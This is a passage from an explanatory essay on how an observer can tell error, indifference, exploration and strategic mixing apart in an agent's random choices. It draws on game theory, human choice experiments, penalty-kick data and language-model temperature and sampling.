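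*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) studies a similar difficulty for a player choosing between strategies. The player can find out whether a strategy works only by using it, but each use also shows the opponent what the strategy does. Past wins can therefore overstate the chance of winning the next game.

If the opponent's strategy is fixed, it becomes part of the transition probabilities and the theorems apply again. Suppose the rival picks an end to block before each attempt, choosing the right end 80% of the time whatever the robot has done. With p_R at 0.8, the move back from the right end succeeds 16% of the time. An observer could recover this figure from a competent robot's bets, but not how much of the difficulty came from the rival. *NashDreamer* (2026) calls such a model a joint-system model rather than a model of the environment. To fix this, it records both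 players' actions during training to separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a table of the rules then needs only nine entries.

Against a fixed strategy, however, the robot has no strategic reason to randomise, because some deterministic policy is again optimal.

The theorems can also cover some opponents who adapt, if their rule for adapting is fixed and the state includes what they remember. For the rival who blocks the end used last, we only have to add that end to the state. This also works for any game with a fixed number of rounds if the opponent starts each game with no memory of earlier ones. The state is then the list of moves so far. Even if the opponent picks a secret plan at the start of each game, Kuhn's theorem lets us replace the plan with a probability for each next move, given the moves so far. These probabilities are the same in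 every game, and the agent can play again to return to any situation that ever occurs.

The original theorem then applies. If an agent is competent enough at either-or goals about the opponent's replies, its policy determines a model of how the opponent responds to each sequence of moves. This is a demanding standard, since two players with two moves each can produce 1,024 sequences in five rounds.

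This approach fails if the opponent never forgets, because the game can't return to an earlier state. It also fails if someone keeps retraining the opponent against the agent's latest policy, because the transition probabilities then change whenever the policy does. The failure rate also loses its meaning, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy, and which policy is best depends on how the opponent would respond to it.

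### What could a theorem about games establish?

As of December 2026, no published theorem appears to show that an agent that does well against opponents who adapt to it must have a model of them. Existing work suggests what such a theorem could say and what it would have to assume.

The nearest result is the theorem of Yamin and colleagues about agents that don't know which of several environments they are in. Yamin and colleagues don't discuss opponents, but we can treat each fixed opponent as an environment. Suppose Row watches an opponent play one game and then plays one game against them, and the opponent either always plays H or always plays T. If Row's expected earnings are within 0.1 of the best possible in both cases, Row must play H at least 97.5% of the time against the opponent who always plays H and at most 10% of the time against the one who always plays T. Row's memory must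 therefore differ between the two cases. This shows that Row can distinguish the opponents, but not that it knows what they want or how they would react to a change in its own play.

A theorem about games would also have to require more of the agent than not losing. Ablin and Cohen (2025), in *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, consider zero-sum games that are symmetric, so that swapping the players' moves swaps their payoffs. Their learner sees the opponent's moves but never learns the payoffs or the transition probabilities, while the opponent may know everything. The learner can still bring its average result arbitrarily close to a draw by imitating the opponent in a suitable way. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of games played.

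No strategy can guarantee more than a draw in these games, so the imitator is nearly optimal when judged by the result it can guarantee. Yet it needs no model of the game or of the opponent's aims. A theorem could rule out the imitator by requiring the agent to beat weak opponents by nearly as much as possible, since the imitator only draws with them.

Experiments with language models also suggest that an agent can play fairly well without a good explicit picture of its opponent. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time, even though its reported beliefs about its opponent were less accurate than a constant guess. When the experimenters gave it beliefs from the simulator, it chose the best action 96.3% of the time. This shows that GPT-5.4 was much better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. A model's reported beliefs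 may differ from what its choices encode, so these results wouldn't contradict a theorem about policies.

A theorem that recovered the opponent's payoffs would need further assumptions. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out that any strategies are in equilibrium if each player's payoff is the same in every outcome. So equilibrium play alone can't rule out that every player is indifferent among the outcomes.

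*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) gets further by assuming that both players in a zero-sum game choose by softmax, each responding to the other's actual mixture. The log-odds of each player's choices then give equations for the payoffs. These equations determine the payoffs only relative to the noise, because careless players with a lot at stake choose the same way as careful players with little at stake. If the observer knows the overall size of the payoffs, and the players don't choose uniformly at random, the observer may be able to recover both the payoffs and the noise. But a game in which each player has two moves gives only two equations for four payoffs, so the observer must already know something about how the payoffs are related.

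### Do people mix as the theory predicts?

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) tested the claim that a player's own payoffs don't affect their equilibrium mixture. They randomly paired 50 economics students, and each pair played a game once. Row chose Top or Bottom and Column chose Left or Right. Row earned $0.80 for Top–Left or Bottom–Right and $0.40 otherwise, and Column earned whichever of the two amounts Row didn't. In two other versions, they changed only Row's payoff for Top–Left.

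| Row's payoff for Top–Left | Row plays Top: predicted | Row plays Top: observed | Column plays Right: predicted | Column plays Right: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 87.5% | 84% |
| $0.44 | 50% | 8% | 9% | 20% |

Nearly all Row players (96%) followed their own payoffs, though they should have ignored the change. Column gained $0.40 from a correct guess whether Row played Top or Bottom, but an observer who assumed equilibrium would infer from the 96% that Column gained 24 times as much when Row played Bottom as when Row played Top.

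The Column players came much closer to the prediction. In equilibrium they would have been indifferent between Left and Right, but with 96% of Row players choosing Top, Right earned Column about $0.78 on average and Left about $0.42. Goeree and Holt suggest that the Column players anticipated what Row would do. If so, their choices were good responses to Row's behaviour rather than part of an equilibrium.

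Experience doesn't remove the effect. Goeree and Holt cite an experiment with a similar game in which Row players still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, explain such results well by combining softmax choice with risk aversion.

Professional footballers come much closer to equilibrium when they take penalty kicks. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side without waiting to see where it goes. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from 1995 to 2000, mostly from the Italian, Spanish and English leagues. Kickers have a stronger side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. (The analysis counts the few kicks to the centre as kicks to the stronger side.) These were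 the scoring rates:

| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weaker side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| Kick to the stronger side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

With these rates, goalkeepers in equilibrium should dive to the weaker side 42.0% of the time, and they did so 42.3% of the time. Kickers should aim there 38.5% of the time, and they did so 40.0% of the time.

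The goalkeepers' choices are the better evidence. If kickers chose each side equally often, goalkeepers would make more saves by diving to the kicker's weaker side. Goalkeepers who followed their own payoffs, like the Row players in the laboratory, would favour that side. Real goalkeepers favour the stronger side, as they must in equilibrium to keep kickers from always aiming there.

The goalkeepers' mixture also reveals the kickers' relative incentives, as equilibrium theory predicts. When the goalkeeper dives to the stronger side, a kicker gains 25.1 percentage points by aiming at the weaker side. When the goalkeeper dives to the weaker side, aiming at the stronger side gains 34.6 points. The ratio of these gains is 0.724. Someone who knew only how often goalkeepers dived each way, and assumed equilibrium, would have estimated this ratio as 42.3/57.7, or 0.733.

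Palacios-Huerta also tested whether individual players did equally well with either side. Among the 42 players with at least 30 penalties each, the test rejected equal success rates for three at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. For any one player this is weak evidence, because a kicker who took 20 penalties to each side and usually scored 80% would need a gap of about 25 points to fail the test. But a joint test of all 42 players found no sign of unequal rates either. Nor did their choices depend on their own or their opponents' earlier ones. (A kicker's equal success rates are really evidence about goalkeepers, whose mixture is what makes the two sides equally good.)

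A later study of penalty kicks, *Further Field Evidence for Minimax Play* (2018), again found equal payoffs and couldn't reject the hypothesis that players choose at random. Evidence from other sports fits the theory less well. Palacios-Huerta describes a study of tennis in which players won equally often with serves to either side but switched sides too often for their choices to be random. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, conclude that players in baseball and American football don't mix as the theory predicts. So an observer can't assume that players are in equilibrium just because they are professionals.

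## How can an observer tell which kind of randomness it sees?

Suppose the robot makes a single attempt, with branch a as a bet on failure and branch b as a bet on success, and it takes branch a 70% of the time. This could be error, indifference, exploration or strategic mixing, and each implies something different about p:

- If the robot errs by softmax with β = 4, p is about 0.39.
- If it is optimal and indifferent, p is exactly 0.5.
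- If it uses Thompson sampling, it considers it 70% likely that p is below 0.5. An agent that started with a uniform prior and saw one success in three attempts would behave almost exactly like this, and three attempts leave p wide open.
- If a rival decides whether the attempt succeeds, and the two are in equilibrium, the rival gains 7/3 times as much from defeating a bet on success as from defeating a bet on failure. There is no fixed p to recover.

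To tell the explanations apart, the observer has to change the robot's situation and see whether the 70% changes. Watching for longer would only give a more precise estimate of the 70%.

### Six tests

The table gives the typical effect of six changes on an agent's choices.

| Change | Error | Indifference | Exploration | Strategic mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the agent's stakes by ten | Mistakes become much rarer | No change | No change | No change |
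| Add a small bonus to one option | Small shift towards it | Agent always takes it | Small shift towards it | No change |
| Repeat the question at once, without feedback | Answers still vary | Answers may vary | Randomness stops | Answers still vary |
| Leave the agent more choices to come | No change | No change | More exploration | No change |
| Give the agent more experience | Little change | No change | Randomness fades | Randomness remains |
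| Change an opponent's payoffs | No change | No change | No change | Split moves |

Each column has exceptions. Raising the stakes reduces only those errors that become less likely when the agent would lose more by making them. Under softmax choice, multiplying the stakes by ten multiplies the log-odds by ten, so the robot would take branch a 99.98% of the time instead of 70%. A robot that slips at a fixed rate would still take it 70% of the time.

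The bonus is the best test for indifference. If it adds 0.02 to the value of branch b, an indifferent robot switches to b completely, while the softmax robot goes from taking b 30% of the time to about 32%. The Thompson sampler also moves by only about two percentage points, so the bonus can't distinguish error from exploration, but more experience can. If the sampler had seen 10 successes in 30 attempts instead of 1 in 3, it would take branch a about 96% of the time. The softmax robot's split wouldn't change, because it already knows p.

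Some exploring agents fail the tests for exploration. Thompson sampling doesn't take into account how many choices remain or whether the agent will see the result, so an agent that uses it keeps randomising even when it has nothing to gain from exploring. On either-or goals, the tests also can't distinguish an ε-greedy agent from one that randomises by mistake, or an agent trained with an entropy bonus from one whose errors follow a softmax. The observer can still recover p in these cases without telling the agents apart.

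A strategic mixer changes how often it picks each option only if it learns that its opponent's payoffs have changed and plays the new equilibrium. People often don't play the equilibrium. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, the Row players responded strongly to their own payoffs, which would not have affected their choices in equilibrium. A bonus may therefore shift a person's strategic mixture too.

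### Asking the same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva ran several of these tests on 80 students. They asked the students to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly chosen round. In some questions, one lottery was clearly better. In the hard ones, neither was. For example, one lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the other paid 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens on the roll of a four-sided die. (Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.)

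When the repetitions of a question were spread among other questions, 90% of the students answered at least one question inconsistently. When the students knew they were getting the same question three times in a row, 71% still did. Nearly all the inconsistent answers were to the hard questions. The students could also pay one token to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

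Exploration can't explain this, since the students learned nothing about their winnings until the end. They also had no opponent who could exploit predictable choices. Indifference is an unlikely explanation too, because differences in expected utility didn't account for which questions produced inconsistent answers, and only one student gave indifference as the reason.

To test whether inconsistent answers were errors, Agranov and Ortoleva put the hard question above to 26 other students at ten times the stakes, with prizes of up to $45. Half of them gave inconsistent answers, compared with 45% in the main experiment. Under softmax choice, raising the stakes tenfold multiplies the log-odds by ten. Someone who splits 70/30 at the original stakes gives inconsistent answers in 63% of sets of three, and at the higher stakes this would fall below 0.1%. The sample was too small to rule out a modest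 fall, but large enough to rule out one of that size.

Of the students who changed their answers when the same question was repeated in a row, 79% said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. Deliberate variation is a fifth kind of randomness, beyond the four explanations considered for the robot. Agranov and Ortoleva model it as the choice of someone who judges each lottery by several utility functions and goes by the most pessimistic result. Such a person can prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one alone. When the robot has an either-or goal, hedging lowers its chance of success just as a mistake does.

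The argument depends on people's tastes not changing in the few seconds between repetitions. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out a change of taste at each repetition, but response times make such changes less plausible. For the hard questions, the students took a median of 7 seconds over the first repetition and 2 seconds over each of the others, and 2 seconds is about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

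Hedging also weakens the bonus test. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) kept one option fixed, varied the value of the other, and let people randomise at every value. Most people randomised in most questions, over ranges that the paper calls "very large". So someone who keeps randomising despite a small bonus isn't breaking a tie, but may be hedging rather than making mistakes.

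### Giving people more time to use what they learn

To test whether people explore, *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) varied how many choices they had left. Students played two slot machines, each paying 1 to 100 points around its own fixed average. The experimenters dictated the first four plays, either two on each machine or three on one and one on the other. The students then had either one free choice or six.

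The analysis used only the first free choice. At that point, students with one choice and students with six had the same kind of information, so a difference between them had to come from the number of choices left. When the machines had been played unequally, the model for this choice was, apart from a preference for one side of the screen,

log-odds of the less-known machine = (R + A) / σ,

where R is how far its average payout so far exceeds the other's, A is a bonus for information, and σ is the amount of noise. Directed exploration raises A, which shifts the point at which someone is equally likely to choose either machine. Random exploration raises σ, which makes choices less sensitive to R. (The noise σ is the inverse of the sensitivity β.)

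The information bonus and the noise both increased when the students had six choices instead of one. The bonus was larger for 25 of the 30 students, and the noise was larger for 28. With six choices, the students chose the less-known machine half the time even when its average had been 8 points lower. The best possible player in this task would use an information bonus but no noise.

An increase in σ only means the model predicts choices less well. Someone may be following a rule the model leaves out, such as avoiding a restaurant whenever a former partner is inside. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) tested for such rules by giving 65 people every game twice without telling them, several minutes apart, with the same payouts in the first four plays.

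If someone picks the machine with the lower average with probability w, independently each time, their answers to the two copies of a game will differ with probability 2w(1 − w), which is 42% for a 70/30 split. If a fixed rule based on the payouts produces the same split, the answers will never differ. The participants fell between these two cases. Wang and Wilson estimate that payout-based rules explain at least 14% of the variability, which leaves up to 86% for chance. Some of that remainder could also come from rules based on something else, such as what the person did in the previous game.

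Both parts grew by about the same proportion when people had more choices left. So the horizon test can detect that variability serves exploration, but it can't show that the variability is random.

### When poor learning looks like exploration

People may also choose the worse option because they have misjudged its value. Suppose someone always takes the option they think is best but updates their estimates imprecisely after each reward. Their choices will look noisy to an observer who calculates the values exactly, even though they never explore or slip.

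*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (Lee, Rouault and Wyart, 2023) separated noise in learning from noise in choice by fitting a model that included both. The data came from two groups, of 154 and 142 people, who chose repeatedly between two options. The model needed both kinds of noise to fit their choices.

Noise in choosing and noise in learning have different effects on how often people switch between options. People with noisier choices switched much more often (rank correlation 0.71), while people with noisier learning switched slightly less often (−0.14). This makes sense because a misjudged value stays in memory and affects the next choice too, whereas noise in choosing starts afresh each time. When the average rewards drifted, making old information outdated, people chose more variably but learned more precisely.

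Wyart and others reported in 2019 that learning noise caused most of the choices that looked like exploration in a similar task. In one version of that task, people saw what both options would have paid, so they had no reason to explore. Their choices still varied, and the model that fitted them best combined noisy learning with always taking the option that seemed better. Showing both outcomes is therefore a useful seventh test, because any randomness that remains is unlikely to be a search for information.

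If the robot has misjudged p, the observer will recover the misjudged value. Repeating the question without feedback won't reveal the mistake, because the robot will give the same answer each time. Training several copies of the robot on the same experience would reveal it if their learning noise is independent, because the copies would then disagree.

### Temperature belongs to the sampler

An observer can often see where randomness enters an artificial agent. A network trained by a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions according to the resulting rewards, outputs a score for each action. A language model outputs a score for each possible next token (a word or part of one). A separate program, the sampler, then picks an option by softmax choice, with the scores as values and a sensitivity of 1/T, where T is the temperature. Halving T doubles the log-odds between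 any two options, and at T = 0 the sampler always picks the option with the highest score.

The temperature can therefore change how often an agent succeeds without changing anything the network has learned. Suppose a goal requires 20 correct actions in a row, each a choice between two, and at T = 1 the network gives the correct action a probability of 95% every time:

| Temperature | Chance of each correct action | Chance of all 20 |
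|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 95% |
| 1 | 95% | 36% |
| 2 | 81% | 1.6% |

Temperature matters less on an either-or goal. If the better branch is almost certain to succeed and the network chooses it 70% of the time at T = 1, the failure rate is about 16% at T = 0.5, 30% at T = 1 and 40% at T = 2. It never reaches one half, because temperature doesn't change which branch the network is more likely to choose. An observer who records which branch the network chooses more often gets the same estimate of p at every temperature, though the guaranteed error bound is looser when the failure rate is higher.

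If the network gives the wrong branch a higher probability than the right one, raising the temperature makes the agent fail less often. For example, an agent that fails 70% of the time at T = 1 fails about 60% of the time at T = 2 and nearly always at T = 0. Setting the temperature to zero makes an agent deterministic, as the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires, but doesn't make it competent.

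Experiments on language models are consistent with this. *LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made models' answers more consistent, but found no clear relation between temperature and accuracy. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), the consistency of GPT models stayed at about 97% or 98% as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5, while Mistral Large's fell from 91% to 61% in one of two tasks. The GPT models may have stayed consistent because they gave their top answer a higher probability. If there are only two possible answers, a model that gives its top answer a probability of 99.9% at T = 1 still gives it 99% at T = 1.5.

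The observer also has to check that the temperature setting works. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which studied language models taking a graduate economics exam, DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting without an error but ignores it. An observer who varied the temperature and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model was decisive.

Even at T = 0, a model may give different outputs for the same input. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes between randomness that designers add through sampling and randomness from the system that runs the model. The second kind is unrelated to the agent's goals or beliefs, so none of the four explanations applies to it.

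### Reading the probabilities

An observer who can read the network's probabilities doesn't need to estimate them by watching it choose. A single reading gives the exact probability, while measuring a probability of 30% with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,100 draws. The estimate of p that Nayebi uses can take these readings directly.

Reading the log-odds directly helps most when a choice is rare. An observer who only watches the softmax robot with β = 40 would need more than 160,000 draws, on average, to see it take the worse branch once. An observer who can read the log-odds of that branch, which are −12, can recover p as easily as from a robot that errs often.

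Readings also make the tests in the table quicker and more reliable. Wang and Wilson had to hide their repeated games among others, but the observer of a network can restore a saved copy, change only the number of choices left, and compare the two readings. The comparison has no sampling error, and the agent can't remember the earlier question.

What the numbers mean still depends on how the network was trained. For an agent trained with an entropy bonus, the log-odds are ideally proportional to differences in value. A language model is first trained to predict text, which it does best by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs. It might put 70% on one answer because 70% of the people who wrote about the question were certain of that answer. The split would then reflect disagreement among writers rather than error or indifference, and an observer who calculated p by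 assuming softmax choice would get a meaningless value.

Reading is harder when a model reasons in text before it answers. Its overall chance of taking branch a is then

q = Σ P(reasoning) × P(a | reasoning),

summed over all the reasoning it might produce. After any one piece of reasoning, the model may be 99% sure of the branch it has just argued for, even if q is 70%. So the observer has to sample many pieces of reasoning, and can then average the probabilities that follow them. This average is at least as precise as a count of the final answers, but hardly better if those probabilities are all close to 0 or 1.

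### Different words, same decision

A language model can express the same decision in many ways. "Go left" and "I'd head for the left end" are different outputs, but they give the robot the same first move. To find the probability that the model chooses left, an observer has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean "left".

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured variation in wording for two older models. At a temperature of 0, the number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. At 0.7, almost every run produced a new output. These results don't show that the models' answers changed in substance, since a model could give the same answer in different words every time.

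By contrast, *LUMOS* (2026) measures the consistency of decisions. It asks a model the same multiple-choice question 11 times, once at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1, and scores consistency as the share of runs that give the most common answer. The score ignores both wording and whether the answer is right. It also somewhat overstates the consistency of undecided models. A model equally likely to give either of two answers would score about 0.62 on average, not 0.5, because 11 runs can't split evenly and the score counts whichever answer comes up more often.

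To avoid the problem of wording, the observer can ask for a single token, such as A or B, and read the probabilities of both. But the model may prefer one letter whatever it stands for, just as some of the slot-machine players may have preferred one side of the screen. The observer can correct for this by asking twice, with the letters swapped, and averaging the two log-odds, which removes a constant preference for either letter. For example, if the model takes branch a 80% of the time when it is labelled A and 55% when it is labelled B, the average gives about 69%.

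### Either-or goals for a language model

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a small simulated environment, not on a language model. They suggest applying it to agents that follow goals written in temporal logic, the formal language they use to define sub-goals, and using the recovered models to debug the agents' behaviour.

With a language model, the observer could describe the goal in words and read the probability of each first move. A binary search over 1,000 attempts would need ten such readings for each transition, or 20 if the observer repeated them with the letters swapped. In the earlier example, where the observer sampled moves instead, it needed 2,650 draws.

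The description of the goal must not reveal the transition probabilities. If it includes the move's 35% success rate, the model can calculate the better bet, and the observer learns only that the model can do arithmetic. The model must have learned about the move beforehand, in training or from a record of earlier attempts.

The observer should also rely on the model's bets rather than the probabilities it states. In the game experiment with GPT-5.4, the model chose well far more often than its reported beliefs would suggest. But even the bets show at most what the model believes until someone carries out some of the attempts.
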